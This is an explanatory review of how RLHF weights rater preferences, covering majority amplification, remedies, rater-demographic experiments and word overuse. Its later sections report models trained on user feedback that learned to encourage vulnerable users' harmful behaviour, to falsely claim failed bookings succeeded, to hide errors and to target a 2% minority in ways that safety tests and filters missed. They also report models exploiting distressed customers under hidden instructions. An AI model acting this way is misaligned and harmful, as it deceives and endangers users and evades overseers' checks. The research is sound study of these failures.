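Developers usually use settings on the right-hand side of this table. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. Its proof of the amplification covers both RLHF and direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that has the same optimum but trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

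Amplification raises pooled approval while making the minority much worse off. In the 60–40 split, if raters approve when they get the answer they prefer, half of each bloc approves before training. After training with β at 0.1, approval rises to 98% in the majority and falls to 2% in the minority, while pooled approval rises from 50% to 60%. Training needs only a record of which answer won more often, so this can happen without any information about who the raters are or whether they form groups.

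Training can raise the probability of an answer other than the majority's favourite. If a model starts with equal probabilities for the three colours and β is 0.1, it ends up answering red about 95% of the time, even though 60% of the raters prefer blue.

The majority's preferred answer can also remain uncommon because the starting model rarely gives it. Suppose that raters prefer a blunt answer to a cautious one by 60–40, but the starting model gives the blunt answer only 1% of the time. With β at 1, an optimally trained model gives it 1.5% of the time. With β at 0.1, the figure is 37%, still less than half. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this problem preference collapse. If the starting model never gives an answer, the trained model won't either, however many people want it and even if the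 reward model represents everyone's preferences perfectly.

To test whether starting models are this lopsided, Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, after initial fine-tuning. In most pairs, the model gave one answer a relative probability close to 1 and the other close to 0. The reward models' preferences were spread much more evenly. But this is weak evidence that the models suppressed minority opinions, because the probability of a text shrinks with each added word, and a long answer can be far less probable than a short one that makes the same point. Xiao and colleagues suspect that length explains part of the result.

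Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty counteracts. Removing the penalty would reduce variety further. Xiao and colleagues prove that the best model would then always give the top-scoring answer, even if raters were split 51–49. The more useful part of Slocum and colleagues' diagnosis is that the KL penalty encourages the model both to vary its answers and to stick to answers that were likely at the start. A developer who lowers β to move the model away from the answers it started with therefore also gives up variety.

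### Remedies and their costs

Developers don't have to use a small β or a lopsided starting model, and real training never reaches the theoretical optimum. But raising β makes the trained model behave more like the starting model, which, as Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out, is not guaranteed to reflect what people want. Stopping training early reduces the distortion, but Xiao and colleagues note that training still moves toward the same distorted target.

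Developers may also have good reason to amplify a majority. If 80% of raters prefer a correct answer and 20% are mistaken, a chatbot that matched these proportions would give the wrong answer one time in five. Slocum and colleagues accept that overweighting the majority can filter out errors. In the Anthropic dataset they used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement is probably noise. Amplification therefore helps when raters disagree by mistake but does harm when they differ in taste, and developers often can't tell which is happening from anonymous comparisons.

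**Separating the entropy term.** Slocum and colleagues propose giving variety its own weight, α, so that β controls only closeness to the starting model. For two answers, the optimum becomes

probability of an answer ∝ (starting probability)^(β/α) × (share of raters who prefer it)^(1/α)

A 60–40 split among raters produces a 60–40 split in the answers when α is 1 and the starting model favours neither answer, however small β is. Slocum and colleagues tested the method on versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. In 32 responses to each of 60 political statements, a higher α produced a wider range of opinions than DPO did, with much less garbled text than the usual method of making each word more random. They didn't check whether this range matched the views of any group of raters.

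In their mathematics tests, the new method solved 58% of hard school-level problems when allowed 128 attempts, compared with 49% for DPO. It did worse than DPO on problems of medium difficulty with a single attempt, solving 5.8% compared with 9.0%. Both results come from a mild setting, with α only 10% above β. Quality fell as they increased α further, and they found that the method worked best somewhere between ordinary training and full proportionality.

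In **preference matching**, Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a reward for variety alone, calibrated so that the best model gives each answer with probability proportional to e^reward. This removes the starting model's influence, and without it OPT-1.3B began to produce gibberish. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, reached 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. Xiao and colleagues therefore kept the KL penalty for text that was unlikely under the starting model and used the new term for the rest.

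This version brought the models' preferences closer to those of their reward models. With β at 1, the gap on Xiao and colleagues' measure shrank from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.17 to 0.89 for OPT-1.3B. However, Llama's answers became more than twice as long, and their perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6. The measure also compares a language model with a reward model, so a smaller gap does not help any bloc whose preferences the reward model underweights.

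Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries to anyone who objects to red's victory over blue. This voting rule gives each answer a probability, chosen so that no alternative would beat the mixture by majority vote on average. In the colour example, it always picks blue. It gives several answers a chance when majorities run in a circle, as when most people prefer red to blue, blue to green, and green to red. Ordinary RLHF would score these three colours equally, and a small accident of training could decide which one it then amplified. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to win comparisons against the strongest possible opponent, approximates maximal lotteries. Gölz and colleagues find that Nash learning also has the best possible worst-case guarantee for average utility.

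But a maximal lottery does not help a minority when a question has only two answers. With a 51–49 split, it always picks the majority's answer, which is a more extreme result than RLHF produces with β at 0.1.

Siththaranjan and colleagues train the reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer, with a wider range where raters disagree. A developer can then optimise the low end of the range, so that an answer scores well only if few people would strongly object to it. They tested this on comparisons that mixed judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, without telling the reward model which kind each one was. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 13% when they used the low end of the range. Using the low end reduced accuracy on helpfulness by about two points. The same rule could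 give a small bloc of raters with extreme dislikes something close to a veto.

Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF in 2024 to make the worst-off group as satisfied as possible. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists it among several methods with an explicit rule for combining preferences, and cautions that some of this work is not yet settled practice. In the 60–40 example, the max–min rule would give each answer half the time.

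| Rule, for a 60–40 split | How often the majority gets its answer | How often the minority does | Pooled approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with β = 0.1 | 98% | 2% | 60% |
| Maximal lottery | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Proportional answers | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| Max–min | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The rules that treat the minority better have lower pooled approval, so a developer who judges them by that number will reject them. Max–min also ignores group size, so it would give the same 50–50 result if the minority were 1% of raters. This makes it important to decide what counts as a group.

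The method also requires the developer to know or infer which raters belong together, information that pooled data lack. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, tried to infer the groups in a simulation with 60 artificial raters, who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. They sorted the comparisons into three clusters and fitted a reward model to each. Accuracy in predicting the raters' choices rose from 47% with one pooled model to 68%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 16 percentage points to 10. This is weak evidence that majorities dominate pooled training, because the three groups were of equal size and the pooled model was less accurate than chance. Gopinadh and colleagues also did not train a chatbot on the results. Doing so would require either combining the three reward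 models by a rule such as max–min, or targeting, which means guessing which kind of user is asking and answering accordingly.

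## Experiments that change who does the rating

The mathematics of reward models shows what training would do if groups of raters wanted different things, but not whether real groups differ enough to change a real model. The most direct way to find out is to train copies of one model on different people's judgements and compare the results. Older studies mostly examined whom a finished model resembled, which doesn't establish why it resembled them.

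### Earlier evidence

In an early check at OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues split InstructGPT's contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested each model on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the choices made by the held-out contractors, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose choices were in the training data. Swapping some contractors for others therefore made little difference. But all of them had passed the same screening, and most of those who answered a survey were under 35 and came from the US or Southeast Asia, so the result may not hold for a more varied pool.

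*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to American opinion-poll questions with those of 60 demographic groups. Models without feedback training came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while OpenAI's feedback-trained models came closest to liberal, well-educated and better-off people. The difference may reflect the raters' influence, but it may also come from example answers that contractors wrote under OpenAI's instructions, which the trained models had learned from too. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the two. Researchers also disagree about how stable models' answers to such questions are, as Christian, Thompson and colleagues note in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026).

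According to *Position*, a paper on disagreement among annotators (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025), developers of major models almost entirely stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds after 2022. Newer studies therefore recruit their own raters or use public datasets and open models.

### Training on one group at a time

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, varied who did the rating. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany, who each rated five answers to prompts about gender on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness. The answers came from a small model without safety training, which the researchers sometimes told to adopt a persona, such as a Republican voter or a believer in patriarchy. About three people rated each of the 1,761 answers, and their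 ratings differed 85% of the time.

Some of the disagreement between raters was associated with their demographics. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. For emotional awareness (recognising and considering the user's emotions), the odds of giving a higher rating were 27% higher for conservatives than for liberals and 44% higher for Black participants than for White ones. These percentages are differences in odds, not in the scores themselves.

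Ali and colleagues then used DPO to fine-tune seven open models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on women's toxicity ratings and another on men's. They did the same with emotional awareness ratings from liberals and conservatives, and from White and Black participants. Both groups in each comparison supplied the same number of ratings. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results from 0 to 1 for toxicity and as either 0 or 1 for emotional awareness.

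| Groups compared | Difference between the two versions | Effect of training on everyone's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Toxicity 0.035 lower with women's ratings | Toxicity 0.242 lower |
| Liberals and conservatives | Emotional awareness 0.049 higher with liberals' ratings | Emotional awareness 0.083 higher |
| White and Black participants | Emotional awareness 0.046 higher with White participants' ratings | Emotional awareness 0.083 higher |

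These differences between groups are small in absolute terms. A gap of 0.049 means that about five more answers in every hundred counted as emotionally aware, which few users would notice. That gap came from replacing an entirely conservative pool of raters with an entirely liberal one. A company that raised conservatives from 20% to 40% of its raters would probably see less change, unless this changed the majority opinion on many questions.

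The toxicity gap between women's and men's versions was about a seventh of the total fall in toxicity from training, but both gaps in emotional awareness were more than half the total gain. The comparison is rough because the group versions learned from fewer ratings. The 138 Black participants, for example, could have supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, while the full pool supplied 5,475.

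For toxicity, the method of pooling mattered more than the raters' gender. Training on every individual rating cut toxicity by 0.242, while training on the majority's rating of each answer cut it by only 0.158. The difference, 0.084, is more than twice the gap between the versions trained on women's and men's ratings. Averaging also leaves just one rating per answer, but it cut toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping every rating. The majority vote therefore probably did worse because it discarded dissent, not because it left less data.

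The group differences were detectable only in the quality that people had rated. Versions trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ detectably in emotional awareness, nor did versions trained on their emotional awareness ratings differ detectably in toxicity. The two qualities were still linked, because training on everyone's toxicity ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.068, nearly as much as training on emotional awareness ratings did. This carryover seems to have come mostly from what the groups' ratings had in common.

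All three group differences were statistically significant and broadly consistent across the seven models, but this may overstate how certain they are. In each comparison, all the models learned from the same two sets of ratings. If one set happened to include unusual raters or answers, all the models would have shifted together. Training on two random halves of the raters would show how large a difference chance alone can produce.

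The experiment also doesn't show whether any group got answers it liked better. GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, and its scores for emotional awareness may match liberals' views more closely than conservatives'. Human experts agreed with its scores 85% of the time in a check of 50 answers, but that doesn't establish whether conservatives would prefer the version trained on conservatives. To measure each group's gain, the researchers would have to ask both groups to rate answers from both versions.

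The experiment also does not test the simplest theory, that a model favours the largest group of raters. Each version learned from only one group, so no group's share of a mixed pool ever varied. If two blocs always disagree and β is 0.1, the standard theory predicts that a bloc's preferred answer will go from 2% of outputs to 98% as the bloc grows from 40% of raters to 60%. Training on several mixtures would show whether the switch is that sharp, and whether it happens at half or at some other share because one bloc is more responsive.

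Demographic groups may also be the wrong groups to compare. Raters within each of these groups agreed with one another on toxicity at between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Members of the same group were far from unanimous, and sorting the same people by taste might have produced larger differences between groups.

### Experts and crowds

Developers also choose between ordinary crowd workers and screened experts. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared the two groups using MultiPref, a public dataset in which two crowd workers and two experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers from six models. The two experts disagreed with each other half the time, so Jha focused on the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and the crowd workers did too. Even on these pairs, the two groups reached different verdicts 23.6% of the time, counting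 a tie as a verdict, and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

Despite this, both pools ranked the six models in the same order. Changing the pool typically moved a model's win rate by about 2 percentage points, and most of the models were further apart than that. Two were only 0.8 points apart, and Jha calculates that they had a 38% chance of swapping places. With ten models spread over the same range, the chance of at least one change in the ranking would be 86%, and with twenty it would be almost certain. A short leaderboard can therefore seem unaffected by who rates it simply because its models are far apart.

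It is unclear how much of this comes from expertise, because two new experts would also sometimes contradict the first two, and a dataset with only two experts per pair can't show how often. Mistakes are probably not the main cause of disagreement, though. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of MultiPref and another dataset, which found that raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples and that plain error explained less than a quarter of those cases.

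Jha suspects that the reversals would carry over into reward models, but did not train any. The reversals might partly cancel out there too, because a reward model learns from thousands of similar comparisons. The scores will barely change if experts and crowd workers differ unpredictably from one pair to the next, but if crowd workers consistently prefer longer answers, for example, a reward model trained on their choices will give longer answers higher scores.

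AI judges can also favour one pool of raters. Jha had three open models judge MultiPref's pairs, and all three agreed with the crowd workers more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. This is some reason to worry about GPT-4o-mini's role in Ali and colleagues' experiment, although Jha did not test that model.

### A large group that models match poorly

Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, seem to have found that models resemble small groups of raters more than large ones, the opposite of what one might expect if the largest group always had the most influence. They had four small Llama and Qwen models label online posts for offensiveness, hate speech and similar qualities, and built a profile of each model from the cases where its label matched no rater's. They compared this with profiles of individual raters and counted how many members of each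 demographic group were among the quarter of raters most similar to the model. A group of average similarity would have 25% of its members in that quarter.

The raters all came from one dataset. Men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa had the lowest figure, about 21% or 22%, whichever of three other datasets Lai and colleagues used to build the models' profiles. These men were also the largest group, with 169 members. Women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania had the highest figure, about 29%.

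This result bears only indirectly on training, because Lai and colleagues used the models as their developers had released them. The 169 men were a large group in the comparison dataset, but the models weren't trained on that dataset, so the men's numbers could not have pulled any model towards them. The result therefore isn't evidence that adding more raters from a group would fail to help that group. Testing that would require training models on these ratings while varying the group's share.

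The gap is also small. At 21.5%, about 36 of the 169 men were among the most similar raters, while an average group of that size would have had 42. Chance could easily produce a difference of six people, especially in the lowest of ten groups. The pattern recurred across models and datasets, but every comparison used the same raters, so the results don't independently confirm each other. When the models' profiles came from the raters' own dataset, the group had the lowest share for two of the four models and was above the 25% average for another.

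### What a model brings from pretraining

Lai and colleagues suspect the mismatch begins in pretraining, when a language model learns to predict large amounts of text. They did not test this, but Christian and colleagues have shown that pretraining can affect reward models, which usually start out as language models. Christian's team had ten leading reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and independence, such as "freedom".

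Differences between raters can't explain this gap, because it appeared even when the reward models learned from identical data. Christian and colleagues trained pairs of reward models, one from Gemma and one from Llama, on the same comparisons with the same settings. With one dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed only during the first third of training. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons from another dataset to bring the two close together. In a test with Alibaba's Qwen, 100,000 comparisons did not close its gap with either Gemma or Llama.

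*RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of reward models, provides similar evidence. In its analysis of several model families, reward models ranked text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models did, whatever data they were trained on.

Pretraining can therefore influence both the probabilities that a chatbot starts from and, through the reward model, the rewards it receives. Lowering β weakens the first influence but strengthens the second.

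This makes pretraining a strong rival explanation whenever a finished model resembles one group more than another. It can't explain the differences between Ali and colleagues' versions, because both versions of each model started from the same point. It may help to explain why those differences were small, since each version learned from a few thousand ratings at most. But most of Christian and colleagues' evidence concerns one-word answers and two kinds of value, so it is less certain how much pretraining affects a page of advice.

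### Overused words and the raters' dialect

A popular theory attributes chatbots' overuse of the word "delve" to their raters. In 2024, the journalist Alex Hern argued in the *Guardian* that ChatGPT had picked up the word from workers in Africa, because it is common in Nigerian business English. If this were true, it would be an unusually visible case of a model learning its raters' tastes.

The evidence for the theory is weak. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, searched a large collection of online news and found "delve into" most often in several Asian varieties of English, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, and not in those of Nigeria or Ghana. This doesn't rule the theory out, because news writing may differ from the business writing that Hern had in mind.

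There is better evidence that some part of training after pretraining encourages such words. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had two versions of a small Llama model continue nearly 10,000 medical abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the text from the version without feedback training and 51 times per million in the text from the version with it. The version with feedback training had also received instruction and safety training, so human feedback is a likely cause but not the only possible one.

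Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people to test whether raters like these words. They chose participants from countries in the Global South, 90% of them in Africa, because technology companies often hire annotators there. Participants chose between two abstracts that differed in how many of the overused words they contained. None of the abstracts contained "delve", partly because people had come to associate it with AI. Raters in Juzek and Ward's earlier study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), already seemed to react to "delve" differently from other overused words.

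With careless responses excluded, Juzek and Ward's participants chose the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time. Chance could explain this result, because 52.4% is only about one and a half standard errors above an even split, going by the figures in a second analysis that allows for repeated choices by the same person (up to 20 each). The main statistical test suggests a reliable preference, but it treats all 4,039 choices as independent.

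If the preference is real, training could greatly enlarge it, so a chatbot could overuse a word that raters like only slightly. With β at 0.1, a model that began by producing the two kinds of abstract equally often would end up producing the preferred kind 72% of the time.

But the experiment could not show whether dialect was responsible, because it had no comparison group from elsewhere. Juzek and Ward suggest two other explanations. Annotators tend to be young, and most of these words were already becoming more common before chatbots existed. Annotators may also skim unfamiliar text and treat formal words as a sign of quality, which people from any country might do.

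Evidence from other languages also makes an explanation based only on dialect less likely. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) describes a study by Juzek in which GPT-4.1 overused a verb meaning "emphasise" in 24 of 34 languages. The overuse could still have an English source, because a habit learned from mostly English feedback might carry over into other languages. A more direct test would be to give people in Nigeria, India and Britain the same pairs of abstracts and vary their reading time.

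## A chatbot trained on simulated users, of whom 2% reward harmful answers

Paid annotators usually judge answers to other people's questions, which gives the model little information about who they are. It can learn more about users who click thumbs up, because they are judging answers to their own questions, often after telling the chatbot a good deal about themselves. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues describe in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* how they trained a chatbot on approval from simulated users of this kind. When only 2% of the users rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to give harmful advice to those users and proper advice to everyone else. The group it targeted was a small, exploitable minority, not a dominant bloc.

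### The training loop

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already undergone safety training, in rounds. In each round, the model talked to simulated users in new situations, drawn from about 130,000 that another AI model had written. A rater model, in most settings a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then scored each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers gave the top-scoring sixteenth of the conversations a thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth a thumbs down, and discarded the rest.

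The researchers trained the model on these labels with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO. KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad, which is all the information a thumbs button provides, instead of from comparisons between answers. It makes answers like the good ones more likely and answers like the bad ones less likely. The updated model then held the next round of conversations, and the researchers repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

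Nobody told the model to deceive or flatter. Its replies vary at random, and if a slightly more indulgent reply gets a higher rating, the next round of training starts from a slightly more indulgent model. A simpler method that only imitated the best-rated conversations produced similar results, more slowly and less reliably, so the outcome doesn't seem to depend on KTO.

### Four settings

At first, every simulated user was "gameable", the researchers' term for someone whom a chatbot can lead to approve by harmful means.

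| Setting | What the user brings | What the user rewards | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A temptation, such as drinking, gambling or theft | Support for giving in | To encourage the user |
| Booking | A request for a ticket, room or table, which fails out of the user's sight | Hearing nothing about an error | To claim success, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of booking |
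| Advice | Indecision about a risky step, such as trying cigarettes | Later replies, if the step turned out pleasantly | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | A question that reveals the user's views | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, although the starting model showed almost none outside the advice setting. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit wondered about taking medicines from work and selling them to buy tickets. The trained model praised the plan and explained how to keep colleagues from noticing.

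Williams, Carroll and colleagues concede that parts of the setup are contrived. The booking tool never works, and the risky step always turns out well for the user in the short run. The political setting is closer to ordinary use. The model gives a socialist and a conservative opposite answers, which is a form of targeting, but it needs only one rule to do this, which is to agree with whatever the question implies. It was already fairly sycophantic in this setting before this training. The therapy setting allowed a harder test, because two people with the same problem might want opposite answers.

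### Two per cent

For that test the researchers divided the therapy users into gameable users and others, who rewarded different answers. If the problem was overspending, the researchers told the rater model to want the chatbot's blessing when it rated as a gameable user, and to want advice against overspending when it rated as any other user. They also put notes on the user's name, age, job, history and character before the user's message, as if the chatbot had compiled them in earlier sessions. The notes implied that gameable users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions.

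Williams, Carroll and colleagues reduced the share of gameable users in steps to 2%. The model still learned to encourage these users, who reward harmful answers, in harmful behaviour while treating the other 98% properly. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share fell.

They also presented a model trained with 10% gameable users with two versions of the same person, a man three days off methamphetamine who was exhausted at work and tempted to take a little more. The model told him to take the drug when the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, but suggested exercise or meditation when the notes described him as open to other ways of managing stress.

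The researchers then let the model write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, and in some cases gave the user's dependence as a reason for going along. This is some evidence that the model had linked the trait to the behaviour, but a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its answer.

The formula for the best model under a KL penalty helps explain why the model learned to give gameable users harmful answers even though they were outnumbered 49 to 1. The formula applies to each prompt separately, and the notes are part of the prompt. If only a gameable user could have produced a prompt, the reward for answering it depends only on gameable users' preferences. The model still needs enough examples to learn the pattern, but they don't have to make up a majority of the training data.

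The comparison with a candidate's public platform also fails for this reason. A candidate who openly courted 2% of voters at the expense of the rest would lose, but the model loses no approval for its harmful answers because the other users never see them. A developer would be unlikely to notice the harm from pooled approval, which 2% of users can move by two points at most. Reporting approval by group would not expose the harm either, because approval rises among the users the model is harming, so somebody has to read the answers to find it.

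### How strong the cue has to be

A note that a user is gullible is close to an instruction, so Williams, Carroll and colleagues tried other cues. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster with these notes than with the notes about character. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" makes a safety-trained model more cautious, so it takes longer to learn that harmful answers are rewarded.

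Other versions left out the notes. When the user's first message made the difference fairly clear, the model learned quickly. When the difference was subtle, it had trouble telling the groups apart after one message but not after two. In the hardest version, both groups opened with identical messages and differed only in how they replied. The model then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

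These checks used an even mix of the two groups, and a cue that works in an even mix may be useless when only 2% of users are gameable. If a harmful answer gains as much approval from a gameable user as it loses from anyone else, giving it raises expected approval only when the user is more likely than not to be gameable. In an even mix, any cue that is more common among gameable users meets that condition, but at 2% the cue must be more than 49 times as common among them as among everyone else.

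The notes about character met that standard easily, because the researchers gave them to every gameable user and nobody else. The favourite colours would also meet it, but the replies in the hardest version probably would not. If a model kept the same rates of 75% and 20% in a population with 2% gameable users, about 93% of its harmful conversations would be with people who dislike harmful answers, and training would push it to stop. The researchers also expect the rates to depend on the mix of users. The experiments therefore show that a model can find an arbitrary cue and can target a tiny minority identified by an obvious one, but not that it can target a tiny minority from weak evidence.

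### Why standard tests missed it

Williams, Carroll and colleagues gave their trained models two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. In one sycophancy test, the model answers quiz questions with and without a hint about what the user believes, and the test measures how much the hint changes its accuracy. In the other, the model gives feedback on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution, and the test measures whether the feedback is warmer when the user claims to like the work or to have written it. In the toxicity test, the model completes sentences, which are scored for offensive language. The therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored no worse than it had before training.

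One reason is that the test questions contain no notes about a dependent user, so they don't trigger the harmful behaviour. Security researchers call such hidden, conditional behaviour a backdoor. Normally an attacker plants it, but here it came from ordinary-looking feedback.

Targeting can't be the whole explanation, though, because models trained only on gameable users often scored about the same as before too. A model that encourages theft may still answer quiz questions honestly and finish sentences politely. The bad behaviour also spread beyond the situations where the model learned it. The model trained to give advice on risky steps lied about bookings, despite having no training on them.

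Williams and Carroll later worked at OpenAI on a method that deals with the missing cues. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. The test therefore includes whatever users had revealed about themselves by then. In the 13 cases where the frequency of some misbehaviour changed by at least half after release, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 12 times, compared with 7 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

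The researchers designed the method to detect new kinds of misbehaviour that occur in as few as 3 in 100,000 replies. If 2% of users were gameable and 1% of their messages invited a harmful answer, such answers could make up 20 in 100,000 replies, common enough to find. But the AI model that grades the replies must also recognise the harm, and in the 2024 experiments this was often difficult.

### Safety data and filters

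Williams, Carroll and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the harm. The first was to mix publicly available safety data, in which people had compared safer and less safe answers, into each round of training. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. But it improved the models' scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have been falsely reassured.

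The second was to have GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried a simple instruction, a long list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that turned the rejected conversations into examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting.

The filter failed in different ways in different settings. In therapy and politics, it removed most of the harmful examples, but the model still became harmful because it learned from borderline conversations that the filter let through and went further in the same direction. In booking and advice, the filter missed the subtler harm, even though the researchers had told it that the user couldn't see errors and that hiding them was deceptive. With filtering, the booking model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, it learned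 to discourage users from taking the trip, which also avoids admitting the error and is harder to detect.

Meta had a related problem with feedback from real users. Han and colleagues found that their reward model for hearts sometimes penalised justified refusals, because users seldom react warmly to them. Removing unsafe examples with a classifier made only a marginal difference, so they relied on a separate reward for safety instead. Safety scores still fell in both versions they trained to earn hearts.

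### Annotators and users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues argue that paid annotators are harder to exploit because the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer, so it can learn only the tricks that work on annotators on average. If 2% of annotators loved flattery and the rest disliked it, flattery would lower approval overall, and training would discourage it. Pooled annotator feedback can still lead a model to favour a bloc, as in Siththaranjan and colleagues' admissions example, but the model has little opportunity to give that bloc different answers. It has more opportunity with users, who may reveal information about themselves in conversation.

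The distinction depends on whether the model's input reveals a rater's tastes, not on whether the rater is paid. Some annotators hold their own conversations with the model before judging it, and their messages can reveal their tastes just as a user's can. Tricks that win approval on average can also do a lot of harm. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found in a study with real people that RLHF could teach models to win approval for wrong answers to factual and programming questions.

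### Do real users reward harmful answers?

The simulated users approved of harmful answers because the researchers instructed the rater model to do so. The experiment therefore shows how a model behaves when some users reward harmful answers, but not how common such users are. Training on real users would have been expensive and, in settings like these, hard to justify ethically.

Real ratings give some support to the assumption. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an AI classifier to identify conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that might distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. In a sample of more than 500,000 interactions rated thumbs up or down, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a thumbs up more often than average.

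Ratings were also above average where users seemed to have actually adopted false beliefs. They were well below average where users had acted on the chatbot's words or moral judgements in ways they often regretted. Users therefore seem to rate harmful answers highly unless they have noticed the harm, which fits the simulation's assumption that users give feedback before the consequences arrive.

But nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer, and people who leave ratings may differ from people who don't. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. That is a sixth of the 2% in the simulation, and vulnerable users aren't necessarily gameable, since someone in a crisis may well want honest advice.

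They also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to score helpful, honest and harmless answers more highly. Selecting its highest-scoring answer from up to 32 for each of 360 risky prompts did not change the share of harmful answers much. A reward model built with other aims therefore need not reproduce whatever incentive raw clicks create to give harmful answers, though this one did little to discourage them.

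*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with real people by Sabour and colleagues (2026). An adviser based on GPT-4o was secretly meant to steer people towards the worse of their options. Their odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, and they still rated the adviser as helpful.

How far real training resembles the simulation depends on how developers use users' clicks. OpenAI gave them some weight in ChatGPT's April 2025 update, while Meta has used them more cautiously in its social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe testing five user signals there, including hearts and thumbs up. They found these signals noisy, so they made trained annotators' preferences the main reward. They used only two of the signals, a thumbs up and whether the user carried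 on talking, to help select example answers for training. This puts less pressure on the model than the simulation did, but it still favours whatever a particular user is likely to reward.

Users of real products also give feedback much less often. In the simulation, an eighth of all conversations got a label, whereas users of Meta AI put a heart on about 0.1% of messages. Scale may make up for this. At that rate, a chatbot that sends 100 million messages a day would collect 100,000 hearts. If 2% of its users were gameable and clicked as often as anyone else, about 2,000 of those hearts would come from them.

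### Newer models

The models in the 2024 experiments were small even by the standards of the time. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters, but those runs repeated only the four basic settings and did not divide users into gameable and other users.

Jiang and colleagues tested 15 models, some from 2026, to see whether the same behaviour could arise in a different way. For each of 540 everyday decisions, they first recorded which of two options each model recommended without instructions to favour either. They then told the model to promote the other option, in an instruction the customer couldn't see. Customers' messages came in matched pairs in which, for example, one customer was very short of money and the other had no money worries.

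Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or money trouble to push the option they had been told to promote. Among the nine open models, money trouble raised the rate of such exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more than its matched control did, and distress raised it by 6.7 points. The rate fell by 3.4 points when customers admitted to knowing little about the subject, so the models didn't exploit every apparent weakness.

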